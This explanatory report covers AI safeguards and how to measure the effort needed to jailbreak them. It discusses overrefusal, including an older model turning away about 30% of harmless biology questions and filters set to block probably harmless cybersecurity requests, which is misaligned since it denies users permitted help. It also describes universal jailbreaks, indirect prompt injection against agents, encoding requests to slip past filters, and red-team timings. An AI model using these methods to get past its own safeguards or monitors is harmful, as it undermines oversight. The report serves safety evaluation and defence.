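# How much effort it takes to defeat AI safeguards, and how far test results apply to deployed systems

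## What are AI safeguards, and what counts as defeating one?

AI safeguards are the measures developers use to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A model trained on enough biology to help a vaccine researcher can also provide information useful to a bioterrorist. Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training text, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the evidence for that approach is early and nobody yet knows how well it works in practice. So companies mostly leave the information in the model and try to block harmful uses of it, with much of the effort going into biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

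OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accepts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that some attacks able to defeat its safeguards across the board will probably exist for any model, and it aims to make them slow and laborious to find. Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is probably impossible. If every safeguard can fail, the more useful question is how many hours, attempts or dollars an attacker needs to defeat one.

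### One request, layer by layer

A user with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 why a step in growing a dangerous virus keeps failing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, that follows the same general plan.

The first safeguard a request meets is trained refusal. OpenAI trains its models on real and synthetic examples of dangerous requests so that the models themselves decline such requests. This works well but misses some requests. When OpenAI tested Sol with no other safeguard in place, the model responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts. Models that refuse more can also turn away harmless requests. GPT-5.4, an older model, did slightly better on the severe prompts (96.1%), but it also refused about 30% of the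 harmless biology questions in the same evaluation, compared with about 1% for Sol.

Filters surround the model. A filter is an automatic classifier, a program that sorts material into categories. It checks what the user typed, what the model is writing, or the internal signals ("activations") that the model produces as it works, and it blocks what it flags in real time. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier decides only whether the conversation touches one of the protected subjects. The virus question does, so it goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a separate language model that works out where the reply falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers. If the activations suggest that a harmful passage is coming, the reply stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks it.

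On a test set that OpenAI deliberately made hard, this system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Combining the biology figure with the refusal figure suggests that about three severe requests in a thousand would get past both layers if they failed independently. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different test sets, and it doesn't account for attackers searching for wording that defeats both layers at once. OpenAI trains refusal separately from the filters to keep the layers from sharing blind spots.

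Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, send blocked requests to a weaker model, which answers instead. Anthropic also sets the filters to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the "safety margin". The margin annoys honest users. It also allows someone to get past the filter without obtaining anything dangerous, which causes a good deal of confusion about what counts as breaking a model.

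If the virus question gets an answer anyway, the company may still have a record of it. Monitoring is the logging and review of use by an operator who can restrict accounts and repair weaknesses. OpenAI calls its filters "monitors", but a filter acts on a message or reply as it passes, whereas monitoring acts on a user's history, possibly long after the conversation has ended. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human one. It can then block more of the account's requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and repair the weaknesses behind them, a policy it says has hurt it with customers.

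Safeguards may also allow a request from one user and refuse the same request from another. OpenAI runs "trusted access" programmes that give vetted laboratories and security professionals help that the filters deny to the public, except in the most dangerous categories. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers had access at first to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an adjustable boundary that makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk.

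All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on machines it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public, and run it on their own machines. The UK AI Security Institute finds that basic techniques cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Whoever runs the model can also switch off the filters, and the developer cannot repair that copy afterwards.

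### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block, but sources differ on which safeguards count. OpenAI uses the word for prompts that get around trained refusal, and it runs its standard jailbreak test on the model without the full set of production safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses it for attempts to get past safeguards of any kind. A jailbreak in OpenAI's sense may therefore fail against the actual product. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 41% that Sol did not refuse might still have been blocked in the version customers used, because refusal is only one of the layers of protection.

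Prompt injection is another kind of attack. It concerns AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. In the more worrying form, which OpenAI calls indirect injection, someone attacks the user by planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows those instead of its assigned task. In direct injection, the user types the instructions, hoping to override rules set by the business that deployed the model, which blurs the line between injection and jailbreaking. A hijacked agent may do something entirely ordinary, such as sending a file, that is wrong only because its user never asked for it, so a filter built to catch talk of weapons won't stop it.

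### Why developers fear universal jailbreaks most

Many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies (2025) contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a "recipe" that a user can apply repeatedly to get harmful and accurate information.

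The fear arises because one answer is rarely enough to get someone a weapon. For biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. For serious cyberattacks, it expects dozens to hundreds of turns, as the model works through the job and reacts to what it finds. OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the quality of the work falls and the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially.

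The effort needed to defeat safeguards grows exponentially with the number of steps in a project only when failure has serious consequences. Otherwise, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose a project has 50 steps and each attempt at a step gets through 90% of the time. An attacker who can retry failed steps without penalty needs about 56 attempts (50 divided by 0.9), barely more than with an unguarded model. But if a single failure ends the project, perhaps because the company closes the account, the chance of finishing is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200, and each further step cuts it by another tenth. Even proportional growth can add a lot of work. If each step needs a new jailbreak that takes an hour to design, 50 steps take 50 hours, whereas a universal jailbreak only has to be designed once.

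Teams differ on how many requests a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, requires more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* required answers to all eight target questions, each comparable in detail to what an undefended model would give. OpenAI first asks its outside testers for forbidden output on "multiple examples", then tries the attack on longer tasks. An attack that got full answers to seven of eight questions would therefore count as universal under FAR.AI's threshold but not under Anthropic's. A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold they used.

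### Four things people mean by "broken"

When somebody announces that they have broken a model, any of these may have happened:

1. **One forbidden reply.** The model answered something that its developer wanted it to refuse.
2. **A reusable method.** The same technique works again, on other requests.
3. **Accurate and useful help.** The answers are correct, and they give the user something that was out of reach before.
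4. **Completed harm.** Somebody acted on the help, and people or systems suffered for it.

Most tests of safeguards count compliance, meaning that the model went along with the request. Compliance shows that the model gave a forbidden reply, and over enough requests it can show that the method used to get that reply is reusable, but it does not show that the reply was useful. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the compliance rates in its own results do not capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

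A jailbroken model can still give good answers, however. OpenAI tested Sol on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, using the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. (With blocking on, the attack's success rate was 10% at first and 0% after repairs.) The UK institute likewise finds that its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards.

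Accurate help from a model does not by itself cause harm. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. That result is worrying, but it concerns written protocols, and someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

Confusing these outcomes can have serious consequences. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It says that several less capable models could identify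 the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, Fable 5 gave a forbidden reply, but the reply gave an attacker no advantage. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could get hold of it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the scoring stops there. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the notorious software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as severe,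 but it would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, has released a first version of a very similar scale. *Explained*, Kumari's news account of that release, cautions that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean anybody has lost data.

### How testers look for weaknesses

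Red teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system in order to find its weaknesses. In expert red teaming, a small group of specialists spends hours or weeks on the attempt. The UK institute does this, and four private organisations spent more than a month testing GPT-5.6 this way before its launch.

Bug bounties and public challenges invite outsiders to try to defeat safeguards, usually with a reward for success. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

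In a capture-the-flag contest, attackers win by extracting a secret or triggering a defined forbidden action, which spares the judges an argument over whether a reply was harmful. (The UK institute also uses "capture the flag" for hacking puzzles that it sets the models themselves. Those measure a model's skill and have no bearing on its safeguards.)

Automated search uses a program to generate and vary attacks in bulk. FAR.AI, for example, combined techniques from a list of more than 60 published ones to make 1,500 attacks on each model, a third of them with expert guidance.

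Testers also differ in how much they can see. A black-box attacker sees only the product's replies, like any customer, while a grey-box tester also sees some of the internals. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed its outside testers the safety reasoner's written reasoning and told them in real time how the filters had labelled their messages. It also gave the UK institute the exact wording of the policies. A tester with this information can work out which layer stopped a request, which an ordinary attacker has to guess, and aim the next attempt at that layer.

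## How is attacker effort measured?

Engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked whether they could measure a computer system's security in the same way. Official schemes of the time, such as the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", graded systems on the protections their designers had built in. The researchers objected that a higher grade did not guarantee that a system would resist attack better in use.

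Time without a breach is a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without one. Measuring the attacker's effort instead turns "mean time to failure" into mean effort to the next breach. If E is the effort the next breach takes, the chance that a system survives an effort of e is R(e) = P(E > e). AI testers who plot attack success rate against hours or attempts are plotting 1 − R(e).

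Littlewood and colleagues used "effort" broadly to include money, elapsed time, the attacker's experience and ability, and anything learned beforehand by practising on a different system. A bribe counted as effort even though paying one takes almost no time. They counted only the first breach through each weakness, because some weaknesses, once found, allow many further breaches with very little effort. Universal jailbreaks can also be reused with very little effort once found.

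Experiments followed, beginning with a pilot that Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues reported in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). For *Security intrusion process* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson invited undergraduates to attack a networked computer system and recorded what the students did. The researchers proposed that an attacker first learns about the system, then tries standard attacks, and finally invents new ones. They expected few breaches in the learning phase, and those mostly by luck.

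### What each unit leaves out

No single unit captures all of this, so AI testers report whichever part they can count.

Expert hours leave out the years it took to become an expert, and often the preparation too. Suppose a specialist breaks a new model in six hours using a technique she spent three months refining on the previous one. The six hours cover only adapting the technique, and someone starting from nothing might need sixty hours or six thousand. Knowledge from earlier tests also reduces the hours recorded. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker guessing passwords, whose list of failed guesses is worth money to the next attacker. A second red team that reads the first team's notes has a similar head start, so its hours will understate the total effort.

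Pooled crowd hours are the total time all participants spend on a public challenge, so an hour from a beginner counts the same as an hour from the most skilled attacker.

Attempts are easy to count from logs, but one attempt might be a message a program wrote in a second and another a conversation somebody planned for a day. Attempt counts also leave out the consequences of failure. If a developer closes an account after 20 blocked messages, an attack that needs 1,000 attempts also needs 50 accounts.

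Computing time suits automated attacks, but it leaves out the work of the people who designed them. A dollar figure comes closest to the 1993 idea because it can combine the costs of wages, computing and lost accounts. In practice, it may include only the bill for running the models. It also falls whenever computing gets cheaper, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes computation as a common scale for the effort of automated attacks. In the paper's hypothetical example, one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another only at the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as 100% broken, although the second took ten times as much work to break.

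Researchers can measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. The researchers add up the operations for the target model, any second model that helps with the attack, and the model that judges whether the attack worked. They then plot the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation spent, and note where the curve reaches 50%.

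One study tested ten open-weight models with three kinds of attack: ready-made templates, rewriting by another language model, and a gradient search, which uses the target's internal calculations to find text that works. Each attack had ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. The results for the smallest and largest models in the Qwen2.5 family show how much the choice of attack matters.

| Attack | Trillions of operations to break half the requests, 0.5-billion-parameter model | The same, 7-billion-parameter model | Requests broken within ten attempts, 7-billion-parameter model |
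|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |

The larger model is 20 times harder to break with gradient search but less than three times harder with templates, which a sensible attacker would use. The effort required by one difficult method is therefore weak evidence of a model's safety unless the tester has also tried the easier ones.

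More training didn't reliably increase the computation attacks needed either. In the Tulu 3 family of models, two later stages of training halved the computation that template attacks needed, and the share of requests on which they succeeded rose from 50% to 90%. Extra safety training on another model made template attacks need slightly more computation but made gradient search more effective. In that same model, succeeding on half the requests took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime, so a single figure for a whole model can hide a subject where its safeguards are weak.

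The study has large gaps. The biggest model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are likely to have, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence. The attacks also needed too little computation to deter anyone. Running all 200 requests on one graphics processor took between half an hour and an hour with the two faster attacks and three to ten hours with gradient search, or between 9 seconds and 3 minutes per request. Computation is a fair way to rank automated attacks on these models, but an attacker is much more likely to run short of skill or accounts.

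### Why an average success rate misleads

Some attackers simply keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against somebody willing to try a hundred times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

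This holds only if every harmful request has the same chance of getting through. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance on each attempt and the other half can never get through. The average is still 1%, so a tester who tries each request once cannot tell the two situations apart. After a hundred attempts at each request, 87% of the weak half will have got through, or 43% of all requests. After a thousand, practically every request will have got through the safeguard with a uniform 1% chance, but only half will have got through the other. To predict how often repeated attempts will succeed, a tester has to know how the weakness is spread across requests as well as the average.

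In real models, success rates can differ widely between prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful prompts while raising the setting that makes a model's replies more random. The average success rate on a single try changed little, but the rates for individual prompts became far more varied. They also warn against comparing one study's single-try rate with another's best-of-many rate, which they liken to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

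Which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues try to predict the results of many attempts from the results of fewer. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. As attempts per request rise from n to N, the share of requests still unbroken is then multiplied by about (n/N)^α, where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will still be unbroken after 1,000. If every request had been equally easy to break,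 only about one in ten thousand would still be unbroken.

From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract (the introduction gives 1.25). A simpler method was off by about 12 points.

Extrapolating much further is risky. The Beta model implies a power law, a pattern that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also examines for repeated attempts averaged over many prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak results follow a clean power law and assumes a different distribution of weakness across requests. The extrapolation depends heavily on the hardest requests, and short tests reveal little about them. If each attempt has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success, a request will survive 100 attempts 99% of the time and look unbreakable,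 but 10,000 attempts would break it 63% of the time. A large number of attempts also means little unless they genuinely differ from one another, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out.

### What a test with no successes can prove

Sometimes a test ends without anybody getting through. If successes arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which plays the same role as (1 − p)^k above. To find the highest rate that is still believable, set this chance to 5%:

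e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

If testers spend 3,000 hours without a success, roughly the time challengers put into a bounty on Anthropic's filters, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about one per 1,000 hours. The test supports a claim that a breach takes at least about 1,000 hours on average. It doesn't support a claim of 3,000 hours, although the true figure could be that high or much higher. For a popular product, 1,000 hours may not be much. If attackers spend 100,000 hours on it, the bound allows for about 100 successes.

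The calculation also treats all hours as interchangeable, so 3,000 people trying for an hour each count the same as one person trying for 3,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues stated this assumption in 1993, called it very naive, and asked whether it was reasonable.

Estimating attacker effort from participants' combined hours fails badly when a few people hold most of the skill. Suppose 300 people enter a challenge and spend ten hours each. Three of them are good enough to break the system once every 50 hours on average, and the other 297 never will. The three experts spend 30 hours between them, so the expected number of successes is 0.6, and the chance that nobody succeeds is e^(−0.6), or 55%. If nobody does, the organisers will see no breach in 3,000 hours and conclude that one takes at least 1,000 hours, when an expert needs only 50 on average.

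If the organisers knew who the experts were, they could apply the same formula to the experts' 30 hours alone, but they would learn only that an expert needs at least about ten hours on average. Adding another 300 beginners would double the overall bound to 2,000 hours without providing any more information about experts. A pooled total therefore means little unless the organisers also report how the hours were divided among participants and how skilled the best participants were.

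The success rate can also change as one person works. Littlewood and colleagues expected attackers to try their most promising ideas first, which would make success less likely over time, and to learn from failure, which would make it more likely. They thought the two effects might roughly cancel out but had no data to show it. If Jonsson and Olovsson are right about the learning phase, many short visits are weaker evidence than a few long ones, because most visitors leave before they know enough to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues also allowed for a system that no amount of effort would breach, in which case there is no mean effort to estimate.

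### Effort per useful answer

All these measures count any forbidden reply as a success, even if it is wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a model's answers become when somebody jailbreaks it. Grading bomb instructions is difficult, so they used questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. They also reworded harmless maths problems to be about bombs and other alarming subjects, which triggered a commercial model's existing refusals.

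They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when it is jailbroken. The measure covers only questions the jailbroken model answered, so it is separate from the attack's success rate. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and a jailbroken copy gets 45% of the ones it answers right, the tax is 50%.

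The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy lost when a model answers through a jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The study found no clear link between a jailbreak's success rate and the quality of its answers. On the reworded maths problems, two jailbreaks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time and would look near-perfect if judged by success rate alone, but accuracy across the jailbreaks tested fell by as much as 26%.

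The jailbreak tax looks much smaller for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's own models. Experienced red teamers had developed most of these jailbreaks against real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7% on average and only 2% under the strongest attack. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models. The mix of attacks may explain some of the disagreement, because most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the text of a request, and weak models often fail to decode it.

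Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the jailbreak tax in their safety arguments. That seems right, although the tax hasn't disappeared everywhere. Across their models, it was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Their main tests were multiple-choice, but in a preliminary experiment in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. In OpenAI's CyberGym test of GPT-5.6 Sol, however, a jailbreak lowered the score by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the loss on long tasks depends heavily on the jailbreak.

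It therefore makes sense to count effort per useful answer. Suppose a jailbreak takes D hours to design, each attempt takes c hours, the model replies with probability s, and a reply is correct with probability u. Getting n useful answers takes, on average:

D + n × c / (s × u)

A universal jailbreak might take 100 hours to design and six minutes per attempt. If s is 50% and u is 80%, getting 50 useful answers takes about 113 hours. A jailbreak tax of 50% raises the total only to 125 hours, because most of the effort went into the design. An attacker without a universal jailbreak might spend two hours crafting each attempt. With the same probabilities, 50 useful answers take 250 hours, and the same tax raises that to 500 hours.

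Both totals assume that the attacker can recognise a correct answer. A novice often can't, and may discover that an answer was wrong only after weeks of failed laboratory work.

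## How long do expert teams need?

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023, and its specialists have found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. Some systems took longer to break than others, so the institute reports how long its specialists needed.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute's best-known comparison covers two leading systems, which it doesn't name, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For each system, an expert red teamer looked for a single attack that would make the model comply with a large share of the biological misuse requests its developer had trained it to refuse. Breaking the older system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, and the red teamer had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two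 attacks worked about equally well, so the institute estimates that the newer system took about 40 times as much effort to break. It says this progress followed extra safeguards at several companies, including better safety training, real-time filters and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks.

A fortyfold increase is large, but seven hours is still only a working day. The ten minutes also covered only finding and applying an attack that somebody else had invented, not the time spent inventing it. If the inventor spent a day on it, the older system may have been about as hard to break from scratch as the newer one. The expert clearly could no longer rely on a ready-made attack for the newer system, which matters because copying an attack takes much less skill than inventing one.

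Each time also comes from a single test, so luck could account for some of the gap. Suppose that two systems are equally hard to break and that successes arrive at a constant rate, as in the earlier calculation for tests with no successes. The chance that the newer system takes at least r times as long as the older one is then:

1 / (1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, and the chance of an increase at least that large from luck alone is 1 in 43, or 2.3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But under the same assumption, the 95% range for the true ratio is about 1.1 to 1,600, so "40 times" is a very rough estimate.

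The UK AI Security Institute cautions that biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and that the test counted compliance rather than accurate or useful help. It also expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but gives no timing. This is plausible for inventing an attack, but a novice who found the public attack on the older system might also have needed little more than ten minutes to use it. The seven-hour attack would likewise be quick for everyone else to use if its inventor published it before the developer fixed the flaw.

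### One team, very different times

The same red team can take minutes or hours to jailbreak a model, depending on what it asks the model for. Davies, who leads the team, says that one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He thinks this explains why public reports of jailbreaks seem to contradict one another, such as when a company publishes strong results for a new model and people on Twitter post its toxic replies soon afterwards.

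This is partly because companies build some filters for only one subject. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a subject is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses. A company can block most detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus and annoy relatively few people. If it blocked every question about software flaws, it would also block programmers who are trying to fix them.

Even within biology, the institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested whether safeguarded models refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. Astra also allowed slightly fewer of the harmless requests (95.3%, against 99%).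 The requests that got through weren't all dangerous, since SecureBio had noted when it tested Sol that such answers can differ a good deal in risk. But an attacker whose request gets through doesn't need to spend five hours or find a jailbreak.

The time needed varies almost as much between developers as between subjects. In the institute's comparison of recent models on biological misuse, Davies says, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The institute usually attributes the difference to how much a company spends on building and testing its defences, and to which of its models get the best ones. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to the safeguards on a particular product. When OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in September 2026, it gave them the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, but not all of the additions it had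 made for Astra. OpenAI rates both models as less dangerous than Astra in cybersecurity, so the difference was deliberate.

How long an attack takes also depends on the form of access. The summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. But the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models took about as long to break as closed models from the less careful developers. It also warns about services that let customers train a hosted model further, or that leave out some of the usual safeguards.

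### Smarter models are not much harder to break

When Davies entered the field, some people thought models would become hard to jailbreak once they were clever enough to understand what an attacker was doing. The institute looked for this pattern in a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which people attacked models in many situations. It compared each model's resistance to a selection of the attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

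The more capable models resisted slightly better, but capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and the competition measured success rates, which may not change in the same way as expert hours. Even so, a trend this weak looks very unlike the 40-fold jump in six months, which Davies attributes to deliberate investment by companies.

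Greater capability can even help the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a language or code that a weaker filter can't understand. This new weakness can appear when a model becomes more capable but its filter doesn't.

OpenAI's results from 2026 fit this account. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's flagship, refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. GPT-6 Luna, the small and cheap model of the newer family, refused 73.8%. OpenAI credits new robustness training for Astra's result. The comparison favors the newer models, though, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. The figures also cover only refusals, and Luna may score well partly because it refuses more requests of every kind.

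### Six hours for GPT-5.5

The institute's timings from 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many steps. That standard for "universal" is harder to meet than getting a few forbidden answers in a chat.

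OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed system prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. Six hours is therefore the effort needed to defeat the safeguards before those updates. It is unclear how much the updates strengthened them.

It's also unclear what the six hours include. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report, also gives a figure of about six hours for what it calls OpenAI's newest chatbot. It separately describes four of the institute's experts attacking an unnamed system with requests about a biological weapon. After the system refused, they used a custom program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. A count of expert hours can therefore leave out a great deal of automated work. Neither article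 says whether the six hours are elapsed time or the total for the team. If four specialists worked together for six hours, the effort was 24 person-hours.

### GPT-5.6 and testers who could see inside

The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting the jailbreaks it found and attacking again after OpenAI strengthened the system. It found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones with further testing.

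The repeated jailbreaks are more worrying than the time any one of them took. If a system has only a few weaknesses, each repair should make the next one harder to find, so each round should take longer. "Often within hours" in every round suggests that the testers weren't close to running out of weaknesses. But OpenAI doesn't publish the number of rounds or the time each took, so the last jailbreak may have taken much longer than the first. Those times would be more informative than another single figure, because they would come from the same team testing the same system.

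However, the institute had grey-box access, which helped it a good deal by showing which layer had stopped each message and why. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time this saved. A customer without that access might need days or weeks to find what the institute found in hours.

In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had given the institute even more access: unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and the ability to switch off selected safeguards and enforcement measures. Testers could then attack one component at a time, which is an efficient way to find weaknesses. But times from such tests leave out setbacks that a real attacker would face, such as banned accounts. A real attacker does have the advantage of working without a set end date.

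The four private organisations that spent more than a month testing GPT-5.6 started on June 3, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published its results. They had similar access, combined human experts with automated methods, and looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI most wanted to block attacks that could keep an agent working through long cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI says it dealt with everything these teams found before launch, but it doesn't say how many of the findings were universal jailbreaks or how many hours each team worked. "More than a month" could mean two people testing in their spare afternoons or twenty working full time. The teams had also tested earlier OpenAI models and brought their techniques with them. OpenAI rightly regards this as an advantage, but it means the month doesn't include all the effort behind the results.

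### No qualifying jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra

Four private organisations tested Astra before its release in September 2026, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Compared with the results for GPT-5.6, this may partly reflect a major improvement. OpenAI had given Astra extra training against jailbreaks, and when it retried older cybersecurity jailbreaks, they no longer produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark.

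For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block and leave the model able to do the relevant work. For cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that ability on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A jailbreak that produced some forbidden text but failed those tasks might have counted under the initial check for GPT-5.6, which required only forbidden output on several examples, but not for Astra. The stricter test is probably closer to what matters for real harm, but it also makes a result of "none found" more likely.

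OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The private teams found nothing that qualified, but that can't mean Astra had no weaknesses to find. OpenAI's internal testers could see Astra's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies. OpenAI says the private teams' access included feedback on which stage had blocked a request, but it doesn't say whether they could also see Astra's reasoning. The difference in access may explain the different results, though OpenAI's searches were also heavily automated.

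The result would be more useful if OpenAI gave the total hours the four teams spent. If they spent 600 hours and their chance of success was constant, finding nothing would support a claim that a jailbreak takes testers like them at least about 200 hours on average. If they spent 60 hours, it would support a claim of only about 20, which isn't much longer than the times for GPT-5.5.

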